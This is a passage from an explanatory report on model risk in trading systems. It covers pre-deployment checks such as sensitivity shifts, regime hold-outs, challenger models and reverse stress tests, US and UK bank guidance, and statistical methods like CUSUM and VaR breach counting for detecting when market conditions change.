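The list should cover every input and every known outside cause, including those the model doesn't use. For each one, the builder writes down its range in the training data and in the longest record available. In the power-price example, the gas price stayed between $2.90 and $3.10 during training. Between 5 and 23 January 2026 alone, the US benchmark ranged from $2.82 to $30.72, so the training data cover less than 1% of that range.

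The list should also include combinations of values. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, wants firms to record each model's "operating boundaries". Its *Model risk management principles for banks* defines these as the range of the data used to estimate the model, including how the variables moved together. In the trucking example, a diesel index of 150 and a crude index of 100 might each be within its own past range, but the two indices had never differed.

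A program can compute the inputs' ranges in minutes. Listing outside causes takes longer because a person has to think of them. An engineer at a power plant would think of gas immediately, but a programmer with only the data file might not, because the file has no column for gas.

A longer record doesn't help if the condition held throughout it too. A comparison with the full history of WTI futures, for example, would not have suggested that prices could go negative. Some causes have no record at all, such as the number of other funds that hold the same shares. The list also doesn't show which entries could do serious damage.

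### Shifting each item on the list

To find that out, the builder changes one item at a time and records how the forecast and the position change. Suppose the power-price model does have gas as an input. Its estimated coefficient is imprecise, as explained earlier, and could easily be 1.5 or 12.5 when the true value is 7. If gas rises from 3 to 9 dollars, the forecast then rises by 9 dollars with the low estimate and 75 with the high one, when it should rise by 42. The change in the forecast shows how strongly the model responds to gas, but not whether that response is correct. To check that, the builder can compare the coefficient with the 7 mmBtu that an efficient gas plant burns per MWh.

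Suppose the model's only inputs are the calendar and the weather. A standard sensitivity program varies both, finds that the forecast changes by sensible amounts, and reports no problem. If nobody has thought of gas, the check fails because nothing in the results points to it.

If gas is on the list, the builder can still test a change in its price outside the model. At a gas price of 9 dollars, a rough calculation from fuel costs gives the 73-dollar electricity price and the short position of 42 lots from the earlier example, while the model's forecast stays at 31. The unchanged forecast is a warning sign here, even though it would look like stability in a sensitivity report.

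The position needs its own column because a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in trades. For *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, a master's project at the University of Exeter, Le Grice (2026) added random noise to the inputs of a system that picks US shares. Noise equal to 5% of each input's standard deviation barely changed the predicted probabilities, but the simulated return for 2025 fell from 51% to 25%. The return was 34% with 10% noise and 3% with 20% noise. The system buys only the six shares it ranks highest and bets against the six it ranks lowest, so a slight reordering probably changed many of its trades. Le Grice describes the decline at low noise as slow, which seems too mild because the return halved at the lowest level tested.

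This check takes only 40 runs for 20 items if the builder shifts them one at a time, once up and once down. Testing every combination of low, normal and high values would take about 3.5 billion runs, so in practice most of the dangerous combinations go untested.

### Holding out whole regimes

Builders usually pick test days at random, which puts days from every regime in both the training data and the test data. In a regime hold-out test, they instead leave one regime out of the training data and test the model on that regime.

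The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the record contains 900 days with gas at about 3 dollars and 100 days with gas at 9, and the model is a decision tree with gas as an input. Leaving noise aside, a random split gives an error close to zero, because the training data include both price levels and the tree only has to reproduce them. If the builder holds out the 100 expensive days, the training data contain no electricity price above 31.70 dollars, so the tree cannot predict a higher one. Its error on the held-out days is at least 41.30 dollars.

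The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for firms the regulator supervises, warns that standard splits may miss such problems because the training and test cases come from the same sample. The builder should also report the error for each regime separately. A model without gas that was wrong by 0.35 dollars on the 900 days and by 42 dollars on the other 100 would have an average error of 4.5 dollars, which is far from its error in either group.

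The test requires one refit per regime, and somebody has to decide where each regime begins. The tested model also differs from the deployed one, because the builder will normally refit on all the data before launch. After that refit, the tree predicts well when gas is at 9 dollars. If gas then goes to 15, electricity costs 115 dollars, the tree predicts 73, and the error is 42 again. The hold-out test showed that a tree of this kind doesn't extrapolate, and adding the 100 days does not change that.

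### Selecting settings across regimes

Builders can also use several regimes to choose a model's settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. Le Grice did this with about 300 large US companies and data from 2015 to 2025. Each model predicted which shares would be in the top or bottom tenth of returns the next day. Le Grice tried 30 combinations of settings for each kind of model and scored them on 2022, 2023 and 2024, training each time on all the years before. The score was

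0.4 · (r / 15%) + 0.4 · (s / 1.5) − 0.2 · (d / 10%) − penalties

where r is the average annual return over the three years, s the average Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) and d the average of each year's largest fall from a peak. A combination that just met all three targets would score 0.6. The penalties grow with the square of the worst year's shortfall, so a single year with a loss of 15% costs at least 1.5 points. Any year with a loss of more than 20% costs another 10. A model therefore can't make up for a collapse in one year with a very good result in another.

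Le Grice compared logistic regression (a simple linear method), XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), a plain neural network, and two neural networks designed for tables of data, TabNet and FT-Transformer. A sixth model averaged the rankings of XGBoost and TabNet. After choosing the settings, Le Grice retrained the models on data from 2015–2024 and tested them on data from 2025.

| Model | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (test) |
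|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −6.2% | −13.5% | −8.6% | −5.7% |
| XGBoost | 9.0% | 8.0% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Plain neural network | 2.6% | −0.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| TabNet | 7.6% | 2.1% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| FT-Transformer | 16.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| XGBoost and TabNet combined | 5.9% | 3.6% | 26.0% | 51.3% |
| S&P 500 index | −19.0% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 18.0% |

All four models that made money in each of the three selection years also made money in 2025. But the plain neural network, which had a small loss in 2023, did better than two of them.

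Le Grice acknowledges not tuning any model on a single year with the same score, so the study can't show whether selecting across regimes helps. The 51% might have been as high with ordinary tuning. There was also only one test year. The combined model's return, adjusted for its exposure to the market, was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but a test across all six models found no significant difference among them (p = 0.352). The returns are probably too high, because Le Grice left out companies that had dropped out of the index by the end of the period and did not count the fees for borrowing shares to sell short.

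It is also unclear whether the three years were different regimes in the sense that matters here. Le Grice found that the distributions of returns and volatility differed significantly between years. But the same test found that all four quarters of 2025 differed from each other, so it would probably find a difference between almost any two periods. The test also can't distinguish concept drift from a change in volatility alone.

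### Comparing versions that score equally

A disagreement test makes use of the underspecification described earlier. The builder trains several versions of a model, varying the random seed, the sample of training days, or the kind of model. The builder then keeps the versions with about the same validation score and looks for conditions under which their forecasts diverge.

For the power-price model with gas as an input, the builder could refit on random resamples of the 250 training days. If the original estimate happened to be right, three of the resulting versions might look like this:

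| Gas coefficient | Root-mean-square error with gas near 3 dollars | Forecast with gas at 9 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.01 | 40 |
| 7 | 5.00 | 73 |
| 12.5 | 5.01 | 106 |

The validation errors are nearly identical, but the forecasts at a gas price of 9 dollars differ by up to 66 dollars. The builder can see from this, without any data from a period of expensive gas, that the model's forecasts at that price are close to guesses.

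The time needed to train extra versions depends on the kind of model. Le Grice's 30 trials took less than 11 minutes for XGBoost and about 19.6 hours for TabNet, so ten extra versions would take a few minutes with XGBoost and most of a working day with TabNet.

Agreement between versions of a model is weaker evidence than disagreement. Every version that omits the gas price forecasts about 31 dollars at any gas price, so the versions agree and are all wrong. The builder should therefore include models based on different assumptions, which the PRA calls challenger models. For electricity, one challenger could forecast the price as the fuel cost of a gas plant plus 10 dollars. Its forecast of 73 dollars would expose the problem, although someone has to think of including gas to build it.

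The validation score also has to measure something relevant to the model's use. Logistic regression and XGBoost had nearly the same accuracy in Le Grice's test year, 78.9% and 79.4%, but one lost 5.7% and the other gained 33.6%. Four-fifths of the shares each day were in neither the top nor the bottom tenth, so a model that never picked a share to trade would have been 80% accurate.

### Working backwards from a loss

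An ordinary stress test starts from a condition and calculates the loss, while a reverse stress test starts from a loss the firm could not accept and searches for conditions that would cause it. The reverse test can uncover causes that nobody had thought to test.

Suppose the trader in the power-price example can't afford to lose 500 dollars, which is about two years of the rule's maximum daily gains. Because the rule sells one more lot for each dollar the price rises, a steady rise of x dollars from 31 dollars costs about x²/2 dollars in total. The trader would therefore lose 500 dollars if the price rose steadily by about 32 dollars, to 63. This calculation doesn't use the price of gas. But if the trader asks people at a power plant what could push electricity to 63 dollars, they will probably name gas at about 7.50 dollars, along with plant failures and extreme weather. Gas did rise above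 7.50 dollars in January 2026.

In this calculation, if the price jumps from 31 to 63 dollars in one step, the rule loses almost nothing that day because it held almost no position beforehand. It loses money when the price rises over several days and the rule sells more each day. A stress test that applies only a one-day shock would miss these losses.

A reverse stress test takes the time of people who understand the market, and its results depend on whom the firm asks. It gives no probability for the conditions it finds. Some will be too far-fetched to act on, and the firm can easily dismiss a realistic one as far-fetched too. Before April 2020, a search for conditions that would ruin a holder of oil futures might have turned up negative prices, and someone might have objected that prices had never been negative.

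A computer can do part of the search. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) built a trading system for eight US shares and looked for inputs that made it behave badly. A neural network used past prices and 13 measures of Twitter activity and sentiment to forecast how much a share would rise or fall between the open and the close. Under a simple rule, the system bought the share at the open and sold it at the close if the forecast rise was large enough.

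Deza and colleagues searched for harmful inputs by choosing a property of the forecast, such as its mean, and a direction in which to push it. Their program calculated the gradient, which is how much the forecast would change for a small change in each input, and slightly shifted the input with the largest effect. If the shift would have taken that input outside its historical range, the program shifted the next most influential one instead. After many repetitions, the forecast had moved but the inputs still looked normal.

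For Charter Communications, pushing the mean forecast up made the rule trade on 75% of days instead of 40%, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. For Autodesk, Deza and colleagues pushed the forecast in six ways. All six made it less accurate, but the return of a stricter trading rule fell in four and rose in two. Searching for bad forecasts therefore does not always find losses. Deza and colleagues could not search for losses directly, because a rule that either trades or doesn't gives no useful gradient.

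Their method would have missed the gas problem because it shifts only the inputs a model has and keeps them within their historical range. It is better suited to finding dangerous combinations of ordinary values, which the one-at-a-time shifts do not test.

Methods for interpreting models have since become common, but many firms use them to rank inputs by importance instead of searching for dangerous ones. These rankings can't include an input that the model lacks. The PRA also warned in 2025 that three popular methods, SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots, are likely to mislead when inputs are correlated, as they usually are. In its comparison, an input whose true rank was 35th sometimes came second. The ranking can also depend on the kind of model. In Le Grice's study, news and internet-search data accounted for 14% of the explanation for logistic regression's choices of shares to buy,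 but less than 2% for XGBoost's.

### Few regimes and repeated tests

Regime hold-out tests are limited because historical data contains few regimes. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), in *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*, point out that there is usually only one path of past data, which doesn't show what might have happened under other conditions. Adding more shares or more frequent prices doesn't solve this. Le Grice's roughly 750,000 observations came from only about 2,500 trading days, and by Poudel's formula those days count as far fewer independent blocks if regimes last long.

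Simulated data can fill some of the gaps, but Cohen and colleagues stress that the program generating the data is itself a statistical model. If it was trained on years of low gas prices, it will mostly generate low prices. The builder can tell it to include gas at 9 dollars, but only if they have already considered that gas prices might change.

With so few regimes, a bad model can pass by luck. Le Grice tried about 161 configurations. If all of them had been worthless, each with an independent 50% chance of making money in any year, about 20 on average would still have made money in all three selection years. With ten independent regimes instead of three, the expected number would be 0.16. Real configurations resemble each other, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

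Repeated testing makes this worse. If a model fails on data from the 2008 crisis, the builder changes it and tries again until it passes. The builder has then used the crisis to choose the model, even though the model was never fitted to those days, so a good result on them is no longer much evidence of how it will perform in the next crisis. Splitting the data differently doesn't help if the builder already knows what happened in 2008 and picks inputs that would have worked.

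A partial remedy is to set aside one regime and use it only once, after all other choices are final. Le Grice did this with 2025, and also fixed the weights in the score before starting. If there are only three or four regimes in total, this leaves two or three for selecting the model. The builder should also record every attempt, including the failures, because some statistical corrections need them. The deflated Sharpe ratio, for example, adjusts a strategy's result for the number of strategies tried. Le Grice could not calculate it because the individual trial results had not been saved.

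### US and UK guidance for banks

Three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 US guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly evolving.

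The UK principles come from the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement in effect since May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. *SS1/23* is more specific than the US guidance on most of the checks described here.

| Check | US guidance, SR 26-2 | UK principles, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
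| List of assumptions | Assess and document key assumptions | Record assumptions, limitations and operating boundaries |
| Shifting inputs | Not named | Sensitivity analysis to find where the model stops working acceptably |
| Whole regimes | Testing on a different period, as one option | Tests across a variety of economic and market conditions |
| Several versions | Comparison of alternative assumptions and methods, as one option | Comparison with challenger models where practicable |
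| Reverse stress test | Not named | Tests with plausible scenarios, but not working backwards from a loss |

In April 2026 the PRA also extended SS1/23 to stress-test models. Banks with permission to use their own capital models should now assess their stress-test models against it, according to the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026). Lagan calls this a genuine tightening in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. The change also matters for reverse stress tests, because a search for dangerous conditions is no more reliable than the model that converts those conditions into losses.

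The industry seems unlikely to demand more detailed rules for AI. Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England reported in a letter to the UK finance minister that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables saw no need for such rules yet.

Neither text is written for hedge funds, which suffered many of the trading losses described earlier. The US regulators advise each bank to look for assumptions that several of its own models share, but the losses of August 2007 came from assumptions that many firms shared without knowing it.

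## Detecting that conditions have changed

Checks before deployment will miss some assumptions, so somebody has to monitor the model's inputs, forecast errors or profit while it runs. Suppose the price of gas jumps from 3 to 9 dollars in the invented power market, and the model's only inputs are the calendar and the weather.

| What to watch | When it is known | What it shows after the jump |
|---|---|---|
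| The model's inputs | Immediately | Nothing |
| The gas price, which the model does not use | Immediately | Three times its usual level |
| The forecast error | Once the electricity price is known | 42 dollars, against typical noise of 5 |
| Profit | After the model has traded | Almost no loss on the day of the jump |

Profit is misleading here because it also depends on the position, which was almost zero before the jump. The gas price gives the earliest warning, but only to someone who has already considered gas as a possible cause. Any cause on the builder's list is therefore worth monitoring, even if the model doesn't use it.

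### Changes that the inputs cannot show

Suppose again that the price moves in the same direction as the day before on 45% of days instead of 55%. If rises and falls stay equally common, the trend follower's only input, yesterday's move, has the same distribution as before. This change is pure concept drift, which can be detected only from the outcomes.

Sanderink puts a limit on what inputs can reveal in general. Let δ be the total variation distance between the inputs in the two regimes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the regimes give to any event. A detector that uses only the inputs, or scores computed from them, then has an accuracy of at most

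½ (1 + δ)

averaged over the two regimes. If δ is 0.2, the best possible detector is right 60% of the time. If δ is zero, it can do no better than a coin toss. The limit also applies to detectors that add up evidence over many days, with δ measured on the whole sequence of inputs.

Sanderink averaged a model's uncertainty scores over 10,000 pictures and used the average to detect a change. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this method scored 0.955 when the pictures were corrupted, but exactly 0.5 when Sanderink changed only the correct labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise reports that pure concept drift changed none of its warning measures in either of the two domains it studied. Those measures could not have changed, because they are calculated from inputs that stayed the same. The result confirms that the program works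 as designed, but adds little to the mathematical argument.

Methods that don't need outcomes are still attractive when outcomes arrive late. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed one at American Express and report that it detects concept drift more reliably than earlier methods under the same computing limits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such methods rely on the inputs and their relation to the outcome often changing together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that they therefore miss a change in the relation alone.

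Whether the two change together depends on the market. In Poudel's study of stock indices, crisis days were easy to recognise from the inputs. But Sanderink's study of US shares tested a warning rule based on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. The rule scored 0.45 at identifying the ranking model's bad days, slightly worse than chance, and raised false alarms in three volatile periods when the strategy was profitable.

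Outcomes may be usable sooner. Sanderink's main measure scored each ranking after 20 trading days. A second measure used the returns from the first part of that period, and for the failures in the study it typically raised an alarm 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of the completed results. *Time to Retrain?* takes another approach, obtaining outcomes for only some of the cases. That suits a lender who can pay staff to review a sample of loans, but it does not help a trader who has to wait for the market.

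### The cumulative-sum test

Forecast errors are noisy, so one large error proves little. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time:

1. Choose two distributions for the quantity being watched: f₀ for the old conditions and f₁ for the change worth detecting.
2. Give each new observation x the score ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. The score is positive if x is likelier under the new conditions and negative if it is likelier under the old.
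3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

Without the reset, years of good forecasts would build up a large negative total, and the evidence of a change would have to cancel it first.

Suppose the power-price errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, and the builder wants to detect a rise of 10 dollars in the average error. If the errors are normally distributed, an error of e dollars scores 0.4e − 2. In the table below, gas becomes more expensive on day 4 and the threshold is 8.5.

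| Day | Error, dollars | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 9 | 1.6 | 8.8, alarm |

None of the four errors after the change is impossible under the old conditions, but four in a row are enough for an alarm.

The speed of detection depends on the average score per day after the change. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

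D = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx

which measures how much information one observation carries about the change. If the mean of a normal distribution moves by m standard deviations, D is m²/2. In the table m is 2, so D is 2.

For a change in the mean, there are exact formulas if observations arrive continuously instead of once a day. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give results equivalent to

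false-alarm interval = (e^h − h − 1)/D

detection delay = (e^−h + h − 1)/D

The false-alarm interval is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. The delay is the average time from a change to the alarm in the worst case, when the running total is at zero as the change comes. Raising the threshold lengthens the interval exponentially but the delay only about linearly. With a threshold of 8.5, the power-price monitor averages one false alarm in about 2,450 trading days, or nearly ten years, and has a delay of 3.8 days.

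*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a tutorial by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), includes an example that shows how much luck affects detection. The mean of a series shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift, although the formula gives an average delay of about 227. Lowering the threshold to 1 would cut the average delay to 74, but in the example it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

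### Two years or three days

Suppose first that a trading strategy stops working and its owner watches the daily profit. The annual Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0. Over one day, this moves the mean by only 1/√252, or 0.063 standard deviations, so D is 1/504. For one false alarm in 2,520 days, the threshold must satisfy e^h − h − 1 = 2,520/504 = 5, which gives h = 2.09. The delay is then

504 × (0.124 + 2.09 − 1) = 612 trading days

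or nearly two and a half years.

If daily volatility triples, D for a normal distribution with a mean of zero is ½(9 − 1 − ln 9), or 2.90. The continuous formulas don't apply, because a single day can push the total far past the threshold. An approximation that goes back to the statistician Gary Lorden gives a delay of ln(2,520)/D = 7.83/2.90, or 2.7 days.

We can check this against a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever one day's return exceeds 3.54 standard deviations in either direction, which also gives one false alarm in about 2,520 days. If volatility triples, 24% of days exceed that limit, so the average wait is 4.2 days. The CUSUM should be at least as fast, so its real delay is probably between three and four days. Lorden's approximation holds only when a great deal of information arrives between false alarms, so it would be useless for the Sharpe ratio, where it gives a delay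 of 3,950 days, longer than the false-alarm interval.

Better software can't reduce the 612-day delay by much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Other statisticians later showed that a slight variant is exactly optimal. Detecting a change much sooner therefore requires accepting more false alarms or monitoring a more informative quantity. If the owner accepts having to investigate a healthy strategy about once a year instead of once in ten years, the delay falls to 142 days.

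The table shows delays for several changes, all with one false alarm in 2,520 days.

| Change | D per day | Average delay, trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0 | 0.002 | 612 |
| Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to −1 | 0.008 | 281 |
| Price moves continue on 45% of days instead of 55% | 0.02 | 151 |
| Average forecast error moves by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 12 |
| Average forecast error moves by two standard deviations | 2 | 4 |
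| Volatility triples | 2.9 | 3 to 4 |

A strategy with annual volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of −1 loses about 11% during a 281-day delay. The trend follower in the third row loses an average of 20 cents a barrel each day, or about 30 dollars a barrel before the alarm.

The quantity to watch is one that changes a lot relative to its daily noise, and volatility and forecast errors usually meet this test better than profit. But forecast errors reveal a failure quickly only if the forecasts were accurate before, as power-price forecasts can be. Forecasts of share returns usually have a very low correlation with the outcomes, so their errors look much the same after the model stops working. If a correlation of r falls to zero, D is only about r²/2 for each forecast. A fall from 0.1 to zero takes about 370 days to detect with one forecast a day, and about 46 days with 20 independent forecasts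 a day. Forecasts for 20 shares are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller.

Yashchin and co-authors used CUSUM to monitor fund managers. According to their abstract, it can detect in 40 months that a fund is doing no better than its benchmark, although people often say this takes 40 years. Forty months is about 840 trading days, which is still slow for an investor whose manager no longer beats the benchmark. They also report in the abstract that CUSUM detects underperformance faster, as in the second row of the table.

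### When the test's own assumptions fail

The one-day rule and the CUSUM monitor also depend on assumptions, and real returns violate some of them. The one-day rule's 3.54 limit assumes that returns are normally distributed. If they instead follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same volatility, the rule gives a false alarm every 115 days on average instead of every 2,520. CUSUM scores based on the normal distribution have the same weakness, because one extreme day counts as strong evidence that volatility has risen. Errors that persist from day to day also cause extra alarms, because CUSUM treats each one as new evidence.

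The user also has to specify f₁, even though nobody knows what the change will be. Zhang and colleagues assume the user knows the smallest plausible shift, and they design the test for it. Larger shifts still trigger the alarm, usually sooner than the smallest one would, although a test designed for them would detect them faster.

Most firms watch more than one series. Zhang and colleagues study several CUSUM tests run in parallel, with an alarm as soon as any test reaches its threshold. They prove that this is close to optimal for detecting the first change when false alarms are rare, even if the noise in the series is correlated. But each series adds false alarms. If ten independent monitors each raise one false alarm every ten years on average, together they raise about one a year.

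A false alarm will eventually occur, however high the threshold, so the user limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one, as Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011) explain in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*. A firm should therefore plan its response to alarms knowing that some will be false.

### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

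A two-sample test checks whether recent inputs could have come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of old and new values below each level and reports the largest gap. Suppose the gas price is an input, and it is higher on two recent days than on any of 250 training days. If days were independent, the chance of this without a change in the distribution would be about 1 in 32,000. Gas prices are not independent from day to day, so the real chance is higher, but the test would still give a useful early warning.

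Such tests can also run continuously. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes a version of CUSUM that compares new observations with a stored sample of old ones, so the user doesn't have to specify f₁. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two observations are, provides a distance d between the old and new distributions. If the kernel's values never exceed K, the worst-case delay is at most

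2h/(d² − a) + 8K²/(d² − a)²

where a is an allowance that keeps the total from drifting upwards before a change. The test gives no guarantee for changes with d² below a. For those just above it, the permitted delay is very long.

Two-sample tests detect many changes that do no harm. A model with the right gas formula is still accurate when gas costs 9 dollars, but the test raises an alarm anyway. Large samples make this worse, because the test then detects shifts so small that they would make hardly any model less accurate. For example, 100 shares over 250 days give 25,000 observations of each input, enough to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations if the observations are independent and the old sample is much larger.

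### Testing whether the error rate has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test for a rise in the model's error, whatever caused it. Their method needs the outcomes, although these can arrive late or for only some cases. It works as follows:

1. Use held-out cases from the old conditions to calculate an upper confidence limit, U, for the old error rate.
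2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the model may become.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower confidence limit, L, for the average error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

The limit L has to stay valid however often someone checks it, but an ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a single check. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, repeated on 250 independent days, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. They show that the usual correction for repeated tests, which makes each test stricter, also controls false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes.

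In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits was tested on altered images. Moving the digits, which looks harmless to a person, was the only alteration that consistently made the network much less accurate. Blurring them or adding zigzag lines visibly changed the images but reduced accuracy much less. A two-sample test could have flagged all three changes, while the test of the error rate separated the harmful change from the others.

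The method needs a lot of data for daily trading. In the simulations, 1,000 held-out cases, equivalent to four years of daily forecasts for a single price, gave a U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate. If the old rate was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, L must exceed about 17.5% to trigger an alarm.

A long good record can also hide a recent change, because the test uses the average error rate since deployment. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 days and on 30% of days after that. Its average error rate won't rise above 15% until about 333 days after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Lorden's remedy of starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any of them does. False alarms are then at least 1/α days apart on average, where α is the false-alarm probability of each test, but the user loses the guarantee that a false alarm will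 probably never happen.

Their guarantee also requires a loss with a known maximum, and they acknowledge that financial losses may not have one. A trader can instead count how often the model forecasts the wrong direction, but this count treats a 42-dollar error the same as a 1-dollar error.

Later work has focused on the detection delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected delay is shorter when the change raises the model's average loss by more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that also controls false alarms and is meant to detect harmful changes quickly. Prediction-powered methods in general fill in missing outcomes with a model's guesses and use the known outcomes to correct their average error. This should help most when outcomes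 are scarce and the guesses are good. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the guesses may be bad too, in which case the evidence has to come from the few real outcomes.

### Counting value-at-risk breaches

Banks have long had to monitor their value-at-risk models by counting breaches. A 99% model should have breaches on 1% of trading days, or 2.5 days in 250. Under the international Basel rules, a multiplier helps determine how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. It is normally 3 and starts to rise at the fifth breach in 250 days.

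If breaches are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution.

| Number of breaches in 250 days | Correct model, 1% breach rate | Faulty model, 2% breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 or more | 11% | 56% |

A correct model therefore has about an 11% chance of a penalty, while a model with twice the stated breach rate avoids one 44% of the time. The second error may be less serious than it sounds, because with normal returns, a breach rate of 2% means that the model underestimates volatility by only about 12%. If volatility triples and the model doesn't adjust, losses exceed the limit on 22% of days, and the fifth breach comes after about 23 days on average. That is much faster than detecting a lost Sharpe ratio from profits, but several times slower than a CUSUM test on the size of returns, because a breach count uses only whether a loss exceeded the limit.

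Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that US banks had more breaches in the second quarter of 2025 than in any quarter since 2021. President Trump's tariffs caused about six weeks of unusually volatile markets that quarter. The individual results and the figures for the following quarters were as follows.

| Quarter | Breaches |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | Goldman Sachs two, with losses of $153 million and $142 million; JP Morgan two, $188 million in total; Morgan Stanley one, $87 million |
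| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Goldman Sachs one; BNY and Citizens also had breaches |
| First quarter of 2026 | Goldman Sachs three; JP Morgan and Bank of America two each; Morgan Stanley also had at least one |

The later figures come from Risk.net's *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* and *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. The Federal Reserve raised JP Morgan's multiplier to 3.5 in 2025, after the bank's third successive cluster of breaches. Goldman's multiplier rose above 3 in early 2026, for the first time in more than a decade.

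Profit alone would have given a different impression, because the largest US banks earned record trading profits in the second quarter of 2025. Goldman's trading revenue averaged $119 million a day over 65 days, or about $7.7 billion in total, and its two breaches cost less than 4% of that. The losses were far from catastrophic, but they suggest the risk models had underestimated how bad a day could be.

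The evidence against any one model is weaker. A correct model has a 14% chance of at least two breaches in 65 days and a 3% chance of at least three. Goldman had six breaches from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If all six fell within 250 days, a correct model would have had a 4% chance of at least six. But Goldman stands out partly because it had the most breaches, and if six independent banks all had correct models, the chance that at least one would have six or more breaches is about 22%. Banks also hold similar positions and face the same news, so their breaches aren't independent. A better test would check whether the breaches came close together and how far each loss exceeded the stated value.

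Bankers told Global Trading that such breaches were a fact of life, given the volatility that tariffs caused. They may be right, but that volatility was also a regime change that the models did not predict. Anyone deciding whether to keep using a model needs to know whether it has since adjusted to the higher volatility, and they can't tell that from the number of breaches alone.

### Looking for regimes inside a neural network

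If a network learned to represent market regimes, its internal activity might reveal a change before its forecasts failed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) first thought they had found such a network. They trained Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of the sequence it reads, on economic data and share data for 50 large US companies from 2004 to 2025. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, separated Mamba's internal activity into features. These features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with no missed cases or false positives (an F1 score of 1.00).

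The result came from leakage, meaning the network had received information about the answers in advance. Another statistical model had assigned each day to a regime using market returns, volatility and interest rates, and the network's inputs included much of the same information. Training had also rewarded the network for identifying the regime. Roy and colleagues removed that reward and three of the overlapping inputs, then repeated the test.

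| Source of the regime prediction | F1, original regime labels | F1, independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Simple regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random features or guesses | 0.077 | 0.315 |

Roy and colleagues judge the trained network's features to be no better than chance on the independent labels, which used data the network had not received. The overlapping inputs and the reward each gave a score of about 0.4 or less without the other, so the perfect result needed both. The original finding had passed several common checks, including tests on later data and on past crises, but these could not expose the leakage because it was present in every period.

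The features were no better at finding when conditions changed. Of the days on which one detector reported a new regime, 2.2% were the start of one, compared with 2.1% when its alarms were shifted to arbitrary dates. A second detector, based on how quickly the network updated its summary, also did no better than chance.

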